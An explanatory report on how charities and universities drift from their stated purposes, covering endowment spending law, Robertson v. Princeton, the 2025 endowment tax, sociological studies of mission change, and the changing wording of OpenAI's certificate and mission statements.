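Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2006). It replaced a 1972 act under which a university could spend a fund's investment gains only while the fund was worth more than the donor had originally given. If a fund created with a $10 million gift fell to $7.5 million, the university could spend only the fund's dividends and interest until the value recovered. Under the new act, it may spend whatever is prudent, subject to the donor's stated intent.

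The board has to consider seven factors, where they are relevant:

- how long the fund should last, and its preservation
- the purposes of the institution and of the fund
- general economic conditions
- the possible effect of inflation or deflation
- the expected total return on investments
- the institution's other resources
- its investment policy

The act assigns no weights to the factors. In a recession, a board could cite the third factor to justify spending more because students need help, or spending less because the fund has shrunk.

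States can adopt a clause that presumes a university acted imprudently if it spends more than 7% of a fund's value in a year, with that value averaged over at least the three preceding years. The university then has to prove otherwise. Spending less than 7% creates no presumption in its favor. The act sets no minimum, so universities have no equivalent of the 3.5% rule that changed the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

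A university that wants to escape a restriction has four routes:

| Route | When it is available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's written consent | For any restriction, if the money still serves the university's charitable purposes | Donor and university |
| Deviation | When a rule on managing or investing the fund has become impracticable or wasteful, or unforeseen events mean a change would serve the fund's purposes better | A judge, after the attorney general has had a chance to be heard |
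| Cy pres | When the purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful | A judge, after the attorney general has had a chance to be heard |
| Small, old funds | When the purpose or restriction has failed in one of those ways, and the fund is worth under $25,000 and is over 20 years old | The university, 60 days after notifying the attorney general |

States can adjust the figures in the last row. Suppose an alumnus gave $20,000 in 1970 to teach students to operate punched-card machines. The college could notify the attorney general, wait 60 days and then spend the money on programming classes. If the fund had grown to $2 million, the college would need a judge's approval, unless the alumnus was still alive and agreed to the change.

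Other changes are harder to make. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an Albany Law Review article, describes a hypothetical charity that wants to extend its program for homeless youth to veterans. Because there are still homeless young people, the charity would probably need the donor's consent, however good its reasons were.

### A spending rule after a 25% fall

Within these limits, most universities set their own spending rule, a formula for how much of the endowment to spend each year. Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026) covers 270 institutions. Three-quarters of them spend a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years. Another 7% raise last year's spending by inflation or a set percentage, regardless of market performance, and 15% combine the two methods.

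A typical formula pays out 5% of the average of the fund's value at the start of this year and of the two years before. Suppose a fund has been worth $1 billion for three years, so the university spends $50 million a year. Then it loses a quarter of its value and stays at $750 million. In the first year after the fall the university spends:

5% × ($1,000 million + $1,000 million + $750 million) ÷ 3 = $45.8 million

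The table compares this with the other two methods, assuming 2% inflation and equal weights for the combined rule. It leaves out the small effect that different spending would have on the fund.

| Year after the fall | Average-value rule ($ million) | Share of the fund's current value | Inflation rule ($ million) | Combined rule ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 6.1% | 51.0 | 48.4 |
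| 2 | 41.7 | 5.6% | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 5.0% | 53.1 | 42.0 |

Under the average-value rule, the university phases in the full 25% cut over three years and spends $125 million in that time, compared with $112.5 million if it had cut immediately. The inflation rule protects current students completely, but by the third year the university is spending about 7.1% of the remaining endowment, at the expense of later students. The 1650 charter contains no guidance for trustees on choosing between the two groups.

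The statute would also have let the board spend more. On these annual values, the optional 7% presumption would begin at about $64 million in the first year, so a board that wanted to use its endowment to get through a bad year could have spent well above its formula before it had to justify the spending in court.

### How universities departed from their own rules

Economists disagree about how a university should spend from its endowment. James Tobin argued in 1974 that trustees should treat all generations equally and so keep payments steady. Fischer Black and Robert Merton treated the endowment as a kind of insurance that a university would draw on more when its other income fell. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues tested both ideas in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2010) and found that universities followed neither.

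"How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks" covers about 200 American doctoral universities between 1986 and 2009, with payout data from 1993. It mostly compares universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, so that a weak local economy does not distort the results. When an endowment rose, universities roughly followed their payout formulas. When it fell, they paid out less that same year than their formulas implied. A 10% loss was associated with a payout about 8% to 11% smaller than otherwise expected, depending on the statistical controls. Under most formulas, a loss during the year should not affect that year's payout.

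The researchers also measured losses against each university's budget. A loss equal to 10% of the budget reduced the average payout rate by 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points. At the 69 universities whose exact payout formula they knew, the rate fell 0.47 to 0.57 percentage points below what the formula required.

These small numbers imply substantial cuts when applied to the $1 billion fund above. If the fund is about as large as the university's annual budget, as the average endowment in the sample was, the 25% loss equals about 25% of the budget. Under the formula, the university would still spend $50 million in the year of the fall. By the full-sample estimate, it would spend about $45 million. By the estimate for the 69 universities, it would spend $36 million to $38 million, roughly what the formula would have reached three years later.

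Brown and colleagues call this "endowment hoarding", meaning that leaders value a large endowment for its own sake. Their best evidence concerns university presidents, who sit on the investment committee in more than two-thirds of cases. At universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office, a loss equal to 10% of the budget reduced the payout rate by 0.46 points. Elsewhere the effect was not statistically significant.

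The law does not seem to explain the cuts. For most of the period, the 1972 act restricted spending from funds that had lost value, but the results barely changed when the researchers recalculated the payouts that the act would have allowed. A president could still have had honest reasons for caution that statistics cannot detect, but it is hard to think of one that would apply only when the endowment was close to its size on the president's first day.

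After a loss equal to 10% of the budget, the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty fell by 2.9% in the same year and a further 6.1% in the next, compared with similar universities. Support and maintenance staff shrank to a similar extent, while the number of administrators did not change measurably. The universities protected their wealth and had fewer teachers as a result, and no board had to amend its charter or published formula to do this. That fits the definition of mission drift better than most of the cases so far.

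### How a restricted gift frees other money

A restriction controls how a university uses the gift, but it has less control over how the university uses its other money. Suppose a university spends $2 million a year of general funds on a nursing school, and a donor adds $1.5 million a year for nursing. If the university keeps up its own spending, the school has $3.5 million a year. If the university withdraws $1.5 million of its own, the school still has $2 million and every dollar of the gift goes to nursing, but the donor has in effect paid for whatever the university buys with the withdrawn money. The Iowa scouting council that set a town's budget as if its gift did not exist did much the same thing.

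A donor can prevent this by fixing a baseline. Princeton and the Robertson Foundation, a charity set up in 1961 to support Princeton's graduate program in public affairs, had one called the Bowen Formula. According to Princeton University's *Excerpts from Princeton’s March 13 filings* (2006), the foundation's board approved it in 1965. Under it, Princeton kept paying the inflation-adjusted cost of the graduate program at its pre-gift size, and the foundation paid for the expansion.

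The foundation's certificate of incorporation did not require this arrangement. It allowed the foundation to "establish or maintain" a graduate school, and maintaining one could include supporting the part that already existed. Princeton calculated that the formula had saved the foundation nearly $210 million over forty years.

Even with a baseline, it can be hard to tell whose money paid for what. Starting in 1999–2000, the public affairs school paid for fellowships for doctoral students in economics, politics and sociology. The foundation's accounts showed costs of $782,376 over three years. Princeton argued that the foundation had paid nothing, because the university had credited it with $902,190 of income from other endowments. Princeton conceded that the arrangement was "prone to misunderstanding" and that some of its own officials had misunderstood it.

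A gift frees general funds only if the university was already paying for what the donor wants to fund. Gifts for new projects can leave the university with less money for everything else. Harvard ended its 2026 fiscal year with a $180 million surplus in restricted funds and an $80 million deficit in unrestricted ones. In its Faculty of Arts and Sciences, unrestricted reserves fell from $207 million in 2023 to $112 million in 2026 while restricted reserves rose (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026, *FAS Unrestricted Reserves Decline Amid Record Fundraising Year*). The faculty's finance chief wants $175 million in unrestricted reserves, about 10% of annual costs. She said unrestricted money had been important in keeping research going when the federal government cut its grants, a use few donors would have thought to specify.

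### Robertson v. Princeton

The Robertson gift led to the best-known American lawsuit over a restricted gift. Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million to create a foundation supporting a school at Princeton. The foundation's certificate described the school as a place where people "dedicated to public service may prepare themselves for careers in government service", especially in international affairs. Princeton appointed four of the seven trustees and the family appointed three. Federal tax law required the university to have control, according to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008).

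The board first split on a vote in 2002, when the university's trustees wanted Princeton's own investment company to manage the fund. Members of the family, including the three family trustees, sued that July. They said Princeton had directed at least $207 million to uses other than training graduate students for government service, according to *University seeking to keep Robertson suit evidence confidential* (2006), a local newspaper report. They asked the court to separate the foundation from Princeton and give them control of it.

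By Princeton's account, the family read the certificate as funding only training for government work in international affairs, while Princeton thought the money could support the whole graduate program. Princeton cited the school's 1962 catalogue, which defined public affairs broadly enough to include some journalism, business and labor work. The catalogue was found in the files of Marie's husband Charles, who had chaired the board for twenty years. Princeton also quoted a 1981 statement by William Robertson, the son who led the lawsuit, calling the school the world's leading institution in its field. Evidence of long practice widened the purpose here but had narrowed it in the Queen of Angels case.

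On October 25, 2007, Judge Neil Shuster ruled on seven motions in 355 pages, which Princeton University's *Judge issues preliminary rulings in Robertson Foundation lawsuit* (2007) summarizes from the winning side's point of view on most of them:

- The foundation could spend realized investment gains as well as dividends and interest.
- The family had waited too long to challenge building depreciation charged before 1996, because the accounts had disclosed it every year.
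- The university's trustees would get the deference that courts give to company directors. Unless the family could show a conflict of interest, it would have to prove that each disputed expense fell outside the certificate.
- The family would not get a jury.

The standard of review mattered most for other charities. According to Indiana University McKinney School of Law's *News Archive*, Shuster refused to apply the stricter rules of trust law to Princeton's duty to its mission, and quoted extensively from Katz's article in favor of leaving decisions to charitable directors. But he did not dismiss the case, and Arenson (2007) reported in *Princeton Faces Trial Over Use of Gift Now Worth $880 Million* that Princeton could still lose the whole gift.

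The Robertson family and Princeton settled in December 2008, six weeks before the trial was due to begin and more than six years after the family sued. The foundation dissolved, and its money went into a Princeton fund. Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008) states that the fund has the same purpose "as understood and interpreted by Princeton". In return, $40 million of foundation money reimbursed the family's legal fees. Another $50 million, paid between 2012 and 2018, went to a new charity that prepares students for government service.

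Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson settlement* quotes William Robertson calling the settlement "more than a slap on the wrist", but the money came out of the gift itself. Besides the $90 million, the foundation had to cover whatever part of Princeton's own costs, estimated at more than $40 million, the university's insurers did not. Together, the two sums came to more than $130 million, nearly four times what Marie Robertson had given, though the fund had grown to more than $900 million by June 2008. Princeton lost some money but gained full control, and the family lost its three board seats, which had been the only regular outside check on how Princeton read the certificate.

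The settlement left the main questions open. No court decided whether a graduate program whose students often take other jobs satisfies a gift for "careers in government service". Nor did a court decide whether Princeton had overcharged the foundation, except for one $62,500 transfer that Princeton admitted was a mistake. Shuster doubted that cy pres or deviation could apply, because nothing seemed to prevent the foundation from doing its work, but he left the question for trial.

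He also never ruled on how much Princeton's baseline payments were worth. If Princeton had no duty to keep paying for the original program, its $210 million was a gift to the foundation and roughly offset the $207 million the family wanted back. But if the Robertsons gave their money on the understanding that it would expand the school, Princeton had only done what it agreed to do and deserved no credit.

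The case also divides opinion on donors' rights. Goodwin's *Ask Not What Your Charity Can Do for You* uses it to discuss perpetual restrictions, which may work as a "dead hand" on a charity as society changes. Donors who want their wishes followed tend to see it instead as evidence that an ordinary donor is unlikely to get a ruling on what a gift meant, since a family with three trustees and its own foundation to pay the lawyers did not get one after six years.

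### A gift for AI at Harvard

In 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, pledged $500 million over 15 years for a new institute at Harvard. The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence brings together research on brains and machines. Harvard could accept the money without reinterpreting its charter, because AI easily falls under "all good literature arts and sciences" and the donors had asked for AI research.

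The wording of the agreement determines what the gift requires from now on. If the institute must study both kinds of intelligence, it could not drop neuroscience to concentrate on chatbots, but it probably could if the agreement gives brain research only as an example. The agreement would also need a baseline like Princeton's to stop Harvard from using the gift to pay for computer scientists it would have hired anyway.

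Unlike the Robertsons, who gave their $35 million at the start, the donors are paying over 15 years and can complain before the next payment, which is much cheaper than a lawsuit. After the last payment, they will be in the same position as other donors.

Using an older fund for AI would raise harder questions. A university with an endowed chair in logic could reasonably appoint someone who works on automated reasoning without asking permission. It would have more trouble using a chair in Greek for AI, because students still want to learn Greek and so the chair's purpose has not failed.

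### The 2025 tax on endowment income

In 2017 Congress imposed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of the richest private universities. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 raised the top rate to 8%. That rate applies to universities with endowments above $2 million per student and at least 3,000 tuition-paying students, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton Endowment Earns 11% Return, Reaches $36.4 Billion*. The 8% rate took effect for Harvard, Yale and Princeton in the fiscal year that began in July 2026.

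Harvard expects to pay about $300 million a year in tax on its investment income, more than the $265 million it spent on need-based undergraduate scholarships in 2026. Blonigen and Lee (2026), in *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*, reported that even before the rate rose, the tax went from $47.3 million to about $207 million in a year because Harvard had realized larger gains. Of this, $181 million came from the endowment. At the new 8% rate, the tax on the same income would have been more than $1 billion, so Harvard had a strong reason to sell investments before the rate rose in July, though the report does not show that it timed its sales for this reason.

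Harvard held its endowment distribution flat at about $2.6 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to pay for the tax, after the fund returned 27.1% in a year. An average-value rule would almost certainly have increased spending after that return. The distribution is about 3.8% of the endowment's current value, not far above the 3.5% that medical research organizations have to spend. The freeze presumably limits payments from restricted funds too, so a donor's scholarship fund would bear part of the tax.

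Harvard also froze hiring and the wages of non-union staff, and its salary bill fell by $104 million in 2026. That summer the Faculty of Arts and Sciences eliminated 165 positions, which could save about $20 million a year. Harvard's finance officers wrote that the budget surplus and the smaller workforce "sit uneasily together". Harvard was also under pressure to cut jobs because of federal research cuts and legal fights with the Trump administration, so it is impossible to say how many job losses the tax caused.

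Yale University warned that the tax would mean "significantly less money" for financial aid, research and teaching. Princeton, whose endowment provides about two-thirds of its net operating revenue, confirmed cuts to staff benefits in September 2026 and said its financial constraints would last several years, according to The EDU Ledger's *Princeton Confirms Deep Benefit Cuts as Financial Belt-Tightening Widens* (2026). The tax is probably only part of the reason there too.

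Supporters argue that the tax encourages universities to spend money on students instead of stockpiling investments. *Trump endowment tax pays off for poorer students* (The College Fix, 2026) describes a New York Times opinion piece that makes this case. The thresholds do create some incentive, since a smaller university could avoid the tax by charging tuition to fewer than 3,000 students, and a richer one could enroll more students to bring its endowment per student below $2 million.

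The incentive is weak for the very richest universities. Harvard would need about 34,000 students, more than it has, to get under the $2 million-per-student line. Above that line, it owes 8% of this year's investment income whether it spends 3% or 6% of its endowment. Harvard made tuition free for undergraduates from families earning under $200,000, but it announced that policy before Congress passed the tax.

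## What studies of many organizations show about money and purpose

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Wellcome Trust, Mozilla and Harvard are all rich and have all survived. An ordinary charity has no billion-dollar portfolio, so it might change its purpose more for money than they did. Sociologists have studied this since the 1940s, at first by examining single organizations closely and later by comparing hundreds of mission statements and tax returns. The close studies found several striking changes of purpose, but the statistical ones have mostly not found that an organization's source of income predicts how its stated mission will change.

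### Farmers, polio volunteers and the YMCA

Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick examined its policy of working through local institutions. The TVA had handed its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges, whose county agents dealt mainly with better-off farmers. In exchange it got the local support it needed to protect its electricity business. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders who could threaten it into its decisions, and they then shape its policy. Using documents and interviews, he traced how the arrangement led the TVA to side with the colleges' allies against a federal agency that helped poor farmers, and to give up a policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its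 reservoirs in public hands.

*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) lists *TVA and the Grass Roots* as one of Selznick's two most cited works. A later history, *Power Plays*, retells the TVA's early years with more emphasis on New Deal political conflicts and "ruthless domination". The history of one agency can't show how much co-optation mattered, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the TVA had run its farm program itself.

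Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938, and its thousands of volunteers raised money against polio through the March of Dimes. David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, published *The Volunteers*, a study of the foundation, in 1957. A polio vaccine was in use by then, and the foundation was about to run out of work. It had to decide what to do with its volunteers' "energy and devotion", according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. Sills interviewed volunteers and concluded that many already valued the organization for more than its fight against polio, so it could take up a new goal without losing them. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects and arthritis. A photograph reproduced by VCU Libraries shows a fundraising sign that names both alongside polio.

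Sills made his argument before the change, which gives it more weight than an explanation written afterward. The foundation's move does not fit the definition of mission drift well. The move kept a fundraising organization alive, but the original purpose had largely been achieved, and the court in the 1961 lawsuit over the foundation's appeals found that polio patients in the county involved were getting adequate care.

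Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton's 1963 study of the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) is the one in which income matters most. The YMCA began as an evangelical body and became a provider of gyms, classes and recreation, with formal religious programs already declining before 1900. Zald and Denton gave four reasons:

- Members paid for what they used, so branches had to offer what people would pay for.
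- The association was a federation, which let local branches change without waiting for the rest.
- Its professional managers had no strong ideology of their own and depended on local boards.
- Its goal of developing character was broad enough to justify almost any wholesome activity.

A lawyer would recognize the last reason, because a broad purpose clause has the same effect. It allowed the YMCA to change, but the motive came from its reliance on paying members. A YMCA funded by an endowment might have kept its prayer meetings and described them as character development.

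### Statistical tests of whether mission follows money

Other early work found funders influencing nonprofits more directly. In a 1966 study, R. A. Scott found that programs for blind people had concentrated on "employable" adults, who appealed more to donors. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of respondents admitted changing priorities or goals to get a particular contribution. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) reviews these findings and tests whether the pattern holds across a whole city's charities.

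The researchers started from a sample of 326 charities around Minneapolis and St. Paul and interviewed the heads of 229 of them in 1980 and 1981. They went back roughly every four years and ended with 155 charities that had survived and had usable mission statements. They recorded which of nine activities and thirteen client groups each statement mentioned. They tested whether the share of a charity's money that came from government, or its reliance on donations and volunteers instead of fees and paid staff, predicted what its statement would list four years later.

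When the researchers analyzed activities and client groups one at a time, funding made no detectable difference in 15 of 17 cases. They concluded that, at least in their sample, "mission did not follow money". Going from no public funding to complete dependence on it multiplied the estimated odds of listing a given activity by about 1.3, but this was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The researchers acknowledge that the four-year gaps in their data may have hidden shorter changes.

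A charity's contacts with other charities did predict change. Koch and his colleagues asked each manager which other charities theirs exchanged information, staff or clients with, and at which ones the manager knew someone personally. If half of a charity's contacts listed an activity, its odds of listing that activity four years later were about 3.6 times those of a charity with no contacts that listed it, after allowing for whether it already did so. Money may still be involved indirectly, since contacts pass on news of grants.

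Bullock (2022), in *Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory*, examined 8,359 tax returns filed by 961 American charities between 2010 and 2021. She found no evidence that commercial revenue or government funding was associated with more mission drift. Management practices meant to limit a funder's influence made no detectable difference either.

*Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift* (Ma, Jing and Han, 2018) measured how closely Chinese foundations' mission statements matched the descriptions of their programs. The measure, cosine similarity, runs from 0 when two texts share no words to 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Personal donations and service revenue were associated with a closer match, while dues and donations from organizations were associated with a weaker one. On this evidence, earning money from services helps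 keep programs and mission together, contrary to what critics of commercial charities expect. But each foundation writes both texts, so a board could raise its score by rewriting the mission statement to describe the services it now sells.

Arguments inside an organization may explain more than any of these financial variables. In *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*, Berlan (2013) followed 152 internationally active nonprofits over 14 years, studied four of them in depth, and found little support for the theory that nonprofits change mainly because of outside pressure. In the four cases, people inside formed coalitions around rival readings of the same mission, and the winning coalition's reading became the one the organization followed. Berlan also describes a nonprofit that created a new post to run its programs and, within a year, had moved from scattered one-off projects to long-term work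 in particular communities without changing its mission statement.

New resources sometimes help a nonprofit's work. Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, compared 5,442 American nonprofits that added a businessperson to their board with similar ones whose new director was not a businessperson. Over the year of the appointment and the two years after it, contributions rose by about 12% and total revenue by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Program spending rose by 4.5% and the number of volunteers by about 12%. Pay for top employees rose by nearly 5%, and the wording of mission statements changed modestly.

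These charities expanded their programs, but less than half as fast as their income grew, and some of the difference went into cash. The design has one serious weakness. A charity already planning to expand may recruit an executive for that reason, and matching on size, sector and past finances cannot rule this out. "Businessperson" is also a loose category, since it includes anyone listed in the study's career database as having once held a position in a private company or a partnership.

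Volunteers can change a nonprofit's purpose for reasons that have little to do with income. In *Social Purpose Formation and Evolution in Nonprofit Organizations*, Kodeih, Schildt and colleagues (2025) studied a nonprofit whose founders had an abstract vision that did not match its daily work. According to *Nonprofits*, a summary by the French business school IÉSEG, frontline volunteers steered it from technology entrepreneurship to helping people into jobs, where they could see results. This change fits the subject's definition of adaptation. A board that held more firmly to the original wording would have kept the less useful purpose.

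### What a change of wording shows

American charities describe their missions in Form 990, an annual tax return that becomes public, so it is possible to compare thousands of organizations year by year. In December 2025, ProPublica used these returns to measure the effect of President Trump's campaign against diversity programs. Its reporters compared mission statements filed in 2025 with those filed the year before, using a list of about 20 terms such as "underrepresented" and "disadvantaged". They used AI to flag subtler edits and reviewed the results by hand. More than 1,000 charities had removed or toned down such language. UNICEF USA, for example, changed its goal for every child from "a more equitable world" to a better world.

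About half of the charities that made these changes reported no government funding, and only a sixth had spent more than $750,000 of federal money the previous year. The half without government funding can't have been directly worried about losing a grant, but they may have feared investigations, or trouble with donors and partners who depended on the federal government. Endowed funders made similar edits. According to Levey's *Concerns Spur Foundation Website Changes*, researchers who checked the home pages of 773 large foundations in April 2025 found that about 64, or one in twelve, had changed their language in apparent anticipation of federal criticism. Like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's cuts to its diversity program, these changes suggest that financial independence does not remove political pressure.

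The filings cannot show what happened to the programs. Galt Foundation, which helps people with disabilities find jobs, told ProPublica that deleting "diversity" and "inclusion" was a business decision and that its mission was unchanged. A spokesperson for the National Association of Community Health Centers also said its mission had not changed. Testing these statements would require counting the people each group served before and after the edits. ProPublica's comparison covers only two years of filings for each charity, so it doesn't show how many would have edited their statements in an ordinary year. Three groups said they had made their changes before the election, as part of routine planning.

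In the Minneapolis data, Koch and his colleagues compared each charity's mission statement with what its manager said it did. The two matched closely for recreation, much less closely for education, and barely at all for science. A mission statement is therefore a fair guide to the field a charity works in, but a poor guide to how much it does or for whom. The study of endowment payouts found that universities cut payments after losses without rewriting anything, so a researcher who read only their mission statements would have missed the cuts.

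The sources have weaknesses. *Research Note* (2026), an article on the reliability of Form 990 data, points out that the figures are unaudited and follow tax rules instead of standard accounting. Charity registers are worse for tracking change. *Charities Speak* analyzed the stated aims and objects of more than 359,000 charities ever registered in England and Wales, but it used the wording from when each charity registered. Its data can therefore show how newer charities differ from older ones, but not how a single charity's aims changed after registration.

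Wording still matters in law. Nonprofit Law Blog's *The Mission Statement* explains that, under charitable trust doctrine, a charity's public descriptions of its purpose, including those on its website and tax forms, may help define its legal purposes. A board that softens the wording of its Form 990 to avoid political criticism may therefore be weakening evidence that an attorney general could later use against it. The changing descriptions in OpenAI's filings may have the same effect.

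### Measuring dependence on one source

Researchers who study funders' influence often begin from resource dependence theory, which holds that organizations adjust to whoever controls the things they need. Tremblay Boire (2014) uses it to work out when large institutional funders are likely to cause mission drift. A common way to measure the risk is an income concentration index, which economists call the Hirschman-Herfindahl index. Take each source's share of total income, square it and add up the results:

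H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

An organization with one source scores 1. With n equal sources it scores 1/n, so ten equal sources give 0.1. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for much more than small ones.

Consider two invented organizations, each with $10 million a year. A clinic gets 70% of its income from a single county contract, 20% from fees paid by 2,000 patients and 10% from 1,000 donors. A food bank gets 90% from 45,000 households and 10% from one city grant. If each category counts as a source, the calculation is:

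Clinic: 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

Food bank: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

The food bank looks far more dependent. But no single household matters to it, whereas the county could close the clinic. The ranking reverses if each payer counts as a source, assuming the patients all pay the same and the donors and households all give the same:

| | Index by category | Index by payer | Largest payer's share |
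|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.54 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Food bank | 0.82 | 0.01 | 10% |

Published figures are usually by category, because tax returns report income that way. Bridgespan (2025) reported that over 90% of American nonprofits with annual revenue above $50 million got most of it from one category, and that most of these nonprofits got at least 90% from that category. Nonprofits in the latter group would score 0.81 or more on the index by category. A high score does not on its own mean that a nonprofit has a funder who can give orders. Households can also act together, as in a boycott, so the index by payer understates some risks.

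The same formula works for assets, but there a high index signals a risk of losses rather than pressure from a funder. In 1992, shares in one company made up about 95% of the Wellcome Trust's income-producing assets, which gives an index of at least 0.90. A fall in those shares could have severely cut the trust's research budget. But the company could not threaten to stop paying unless the trust changed its grants, because the trust controlled the company. By contrast, the search companies that supply most of Mozilla's income can decline to renew their agreements.

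After selling its shares, the Wellcome Trust still had a single source of income, its portfolio. Its income index, calculated by category, is therefore 1, the worst possible score, though the trust is about as independent as a charity can be. Concentrated assets can still affect a board's judgment, since trustees who own most of a company may hesitate to fund work that would hurt it. An income index doesn't measure that pressure.

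### Survivors, baselines and cause

Most of these studies include only organizations that lasted. The Minneapolis study lost almost a third of its charities between the first interviews and the last, and it warns that the remaining ones may have survived because they stuck to their missions. Studying only survivors could also exaggerate how many organizations change. Suppose 100 charities lose their main grant. Forty redesign their programs to win a government contract, and survive. Sixty refuse, and half of those close. A researcher who studies the 70 survivors will find that 57% changed, though only 40% of the original 100 did.

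Whether a charity closes is related to its finances, so studies that leave out closed charities can be biased. Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019) followed American public charities from 2005 to 2015 and found that those spending very little or very much on either staff pay or fundraising were more likely to close than those in between. Wang and Elfenbein required five consecutive years of filings from every organization in their main sample, so a charity that added an executive and then closed would not appear in their results. The famous cases are even more selective, since few people write histories of trusts that ran out of money.

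Even with every closed charity in the data, a researcher would need a way to measure how far an organization had moved from its purpose. The YMCA shows how hard that is. In 1957 Christianity Today argued that its founders' social work had grown out of personal faith, and asked in an editorial whether the association would recover its gospel. Stern recounts in *Real or Rogue Charity?* that from about 1980 commercial health clubs attacked the YMCA for serving some of the same customers as they did while keeping its tax exemption. A YMCA that gave free swimming lessons to poor children, with no prayers, would have met the health clubs' standard of charity for people who could not pay, but not the magazine's standard of evangelism.

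Measuring drift by changes in a text avoids taking sides, but it treats every edit alike. If a hospital added "and their families" after "patients", a computer would score it as having drifted, even if its nurses had been looking after families for years. Wang and Elfenbein accept this and say that whether a change counts as drift depends on one's "baseline view of the mission". Vague missions make the problem worse, so drift is hardest to measure under the broad clauses that give boards the most discretion.

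It is also hard to establish cause. If charities with more government contracts also serve more government priorities, the contracts may have changed them, or they may have applied for contracts because they already wanted to do that work. Koch and his colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about contacts, since charities may form ties with those they already plan to resemble. To identify the effect of money, researchers need a change in income that the organization did not choose. Market losses provided one for the research on endowments, but changes in donations and government funding rarely do. The federal orders of 2025 were a shock of this kind, but even charities without government money rewrote their missions, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

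## From nonprofit charter to public benefit corporation: OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a Delaware charity for AI research. Today a charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. OpenAI's investors set explicit conditions on their investments. A federal trial and two state investigations made many of OpenAI's documents public.

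### The purpose clause and the "Charter"

Under its certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015, OpenAI's specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to make it open source "when applicable". The fifth article "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to these purposes. The certificate contains nothing about safety.

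OpenAI sent California a copy of its certificate with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), more than nineteen months after it received its first assets. The deadline was thirty days. On the form, it described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it hoped to "openly share its plans and capabilities". Both phrases came from the mission statement, which the board could rewrite on its own, and neither appears in the certificate.

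The board could rewrite the certificate almost as easily. The first bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members, and gave members the power to elect and dismiss directors and amend the certificate by vote. OpenAI amended it on April 23, 2020, according to a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest advocates. The new clause commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity.

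The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes this mission as "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". It also dates the mission to 2015, although that year's certificate mentions neither AGI nor safety. Mozilla has similarly presented new wording as the original, but here the outside enforcer did it. The older clause might still matter because the fifth article dedicated the property irrevocably, so an enforcer could argue that money OpenAI received before April 2020 remains bound to the 2015 purposes, including open source. No court has ruled on this.

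In 2018 OpenAI also published its Charter, a set of principles rather than a legal charter. It covers broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. It also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

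The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and what counts as close. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how it would carry out the promise. But the Charter had some contractual weight for a few years. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) opens by warning the investors who signed it that the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles comes before any obligation to make a profit.

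### Six mission lines in nine tax filings

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, collected the mission lines from OpenAI's Form 990 filings.

| Filing for | The mission as worded | What OpenAI dropped from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", unconstrained by a need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly | |
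| 2018 and 2019 | The same, without the last part | The wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2020 | Nearly the same | "As a whole" |
| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", still unconstrained; develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | Helping "the world" to build it |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same, but the AI now "safely benefits humanity" | Nothing of substance |
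| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | "Safely", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", the promise to deploy safe AI, and the aim of spreading the benefits widely and evenly |

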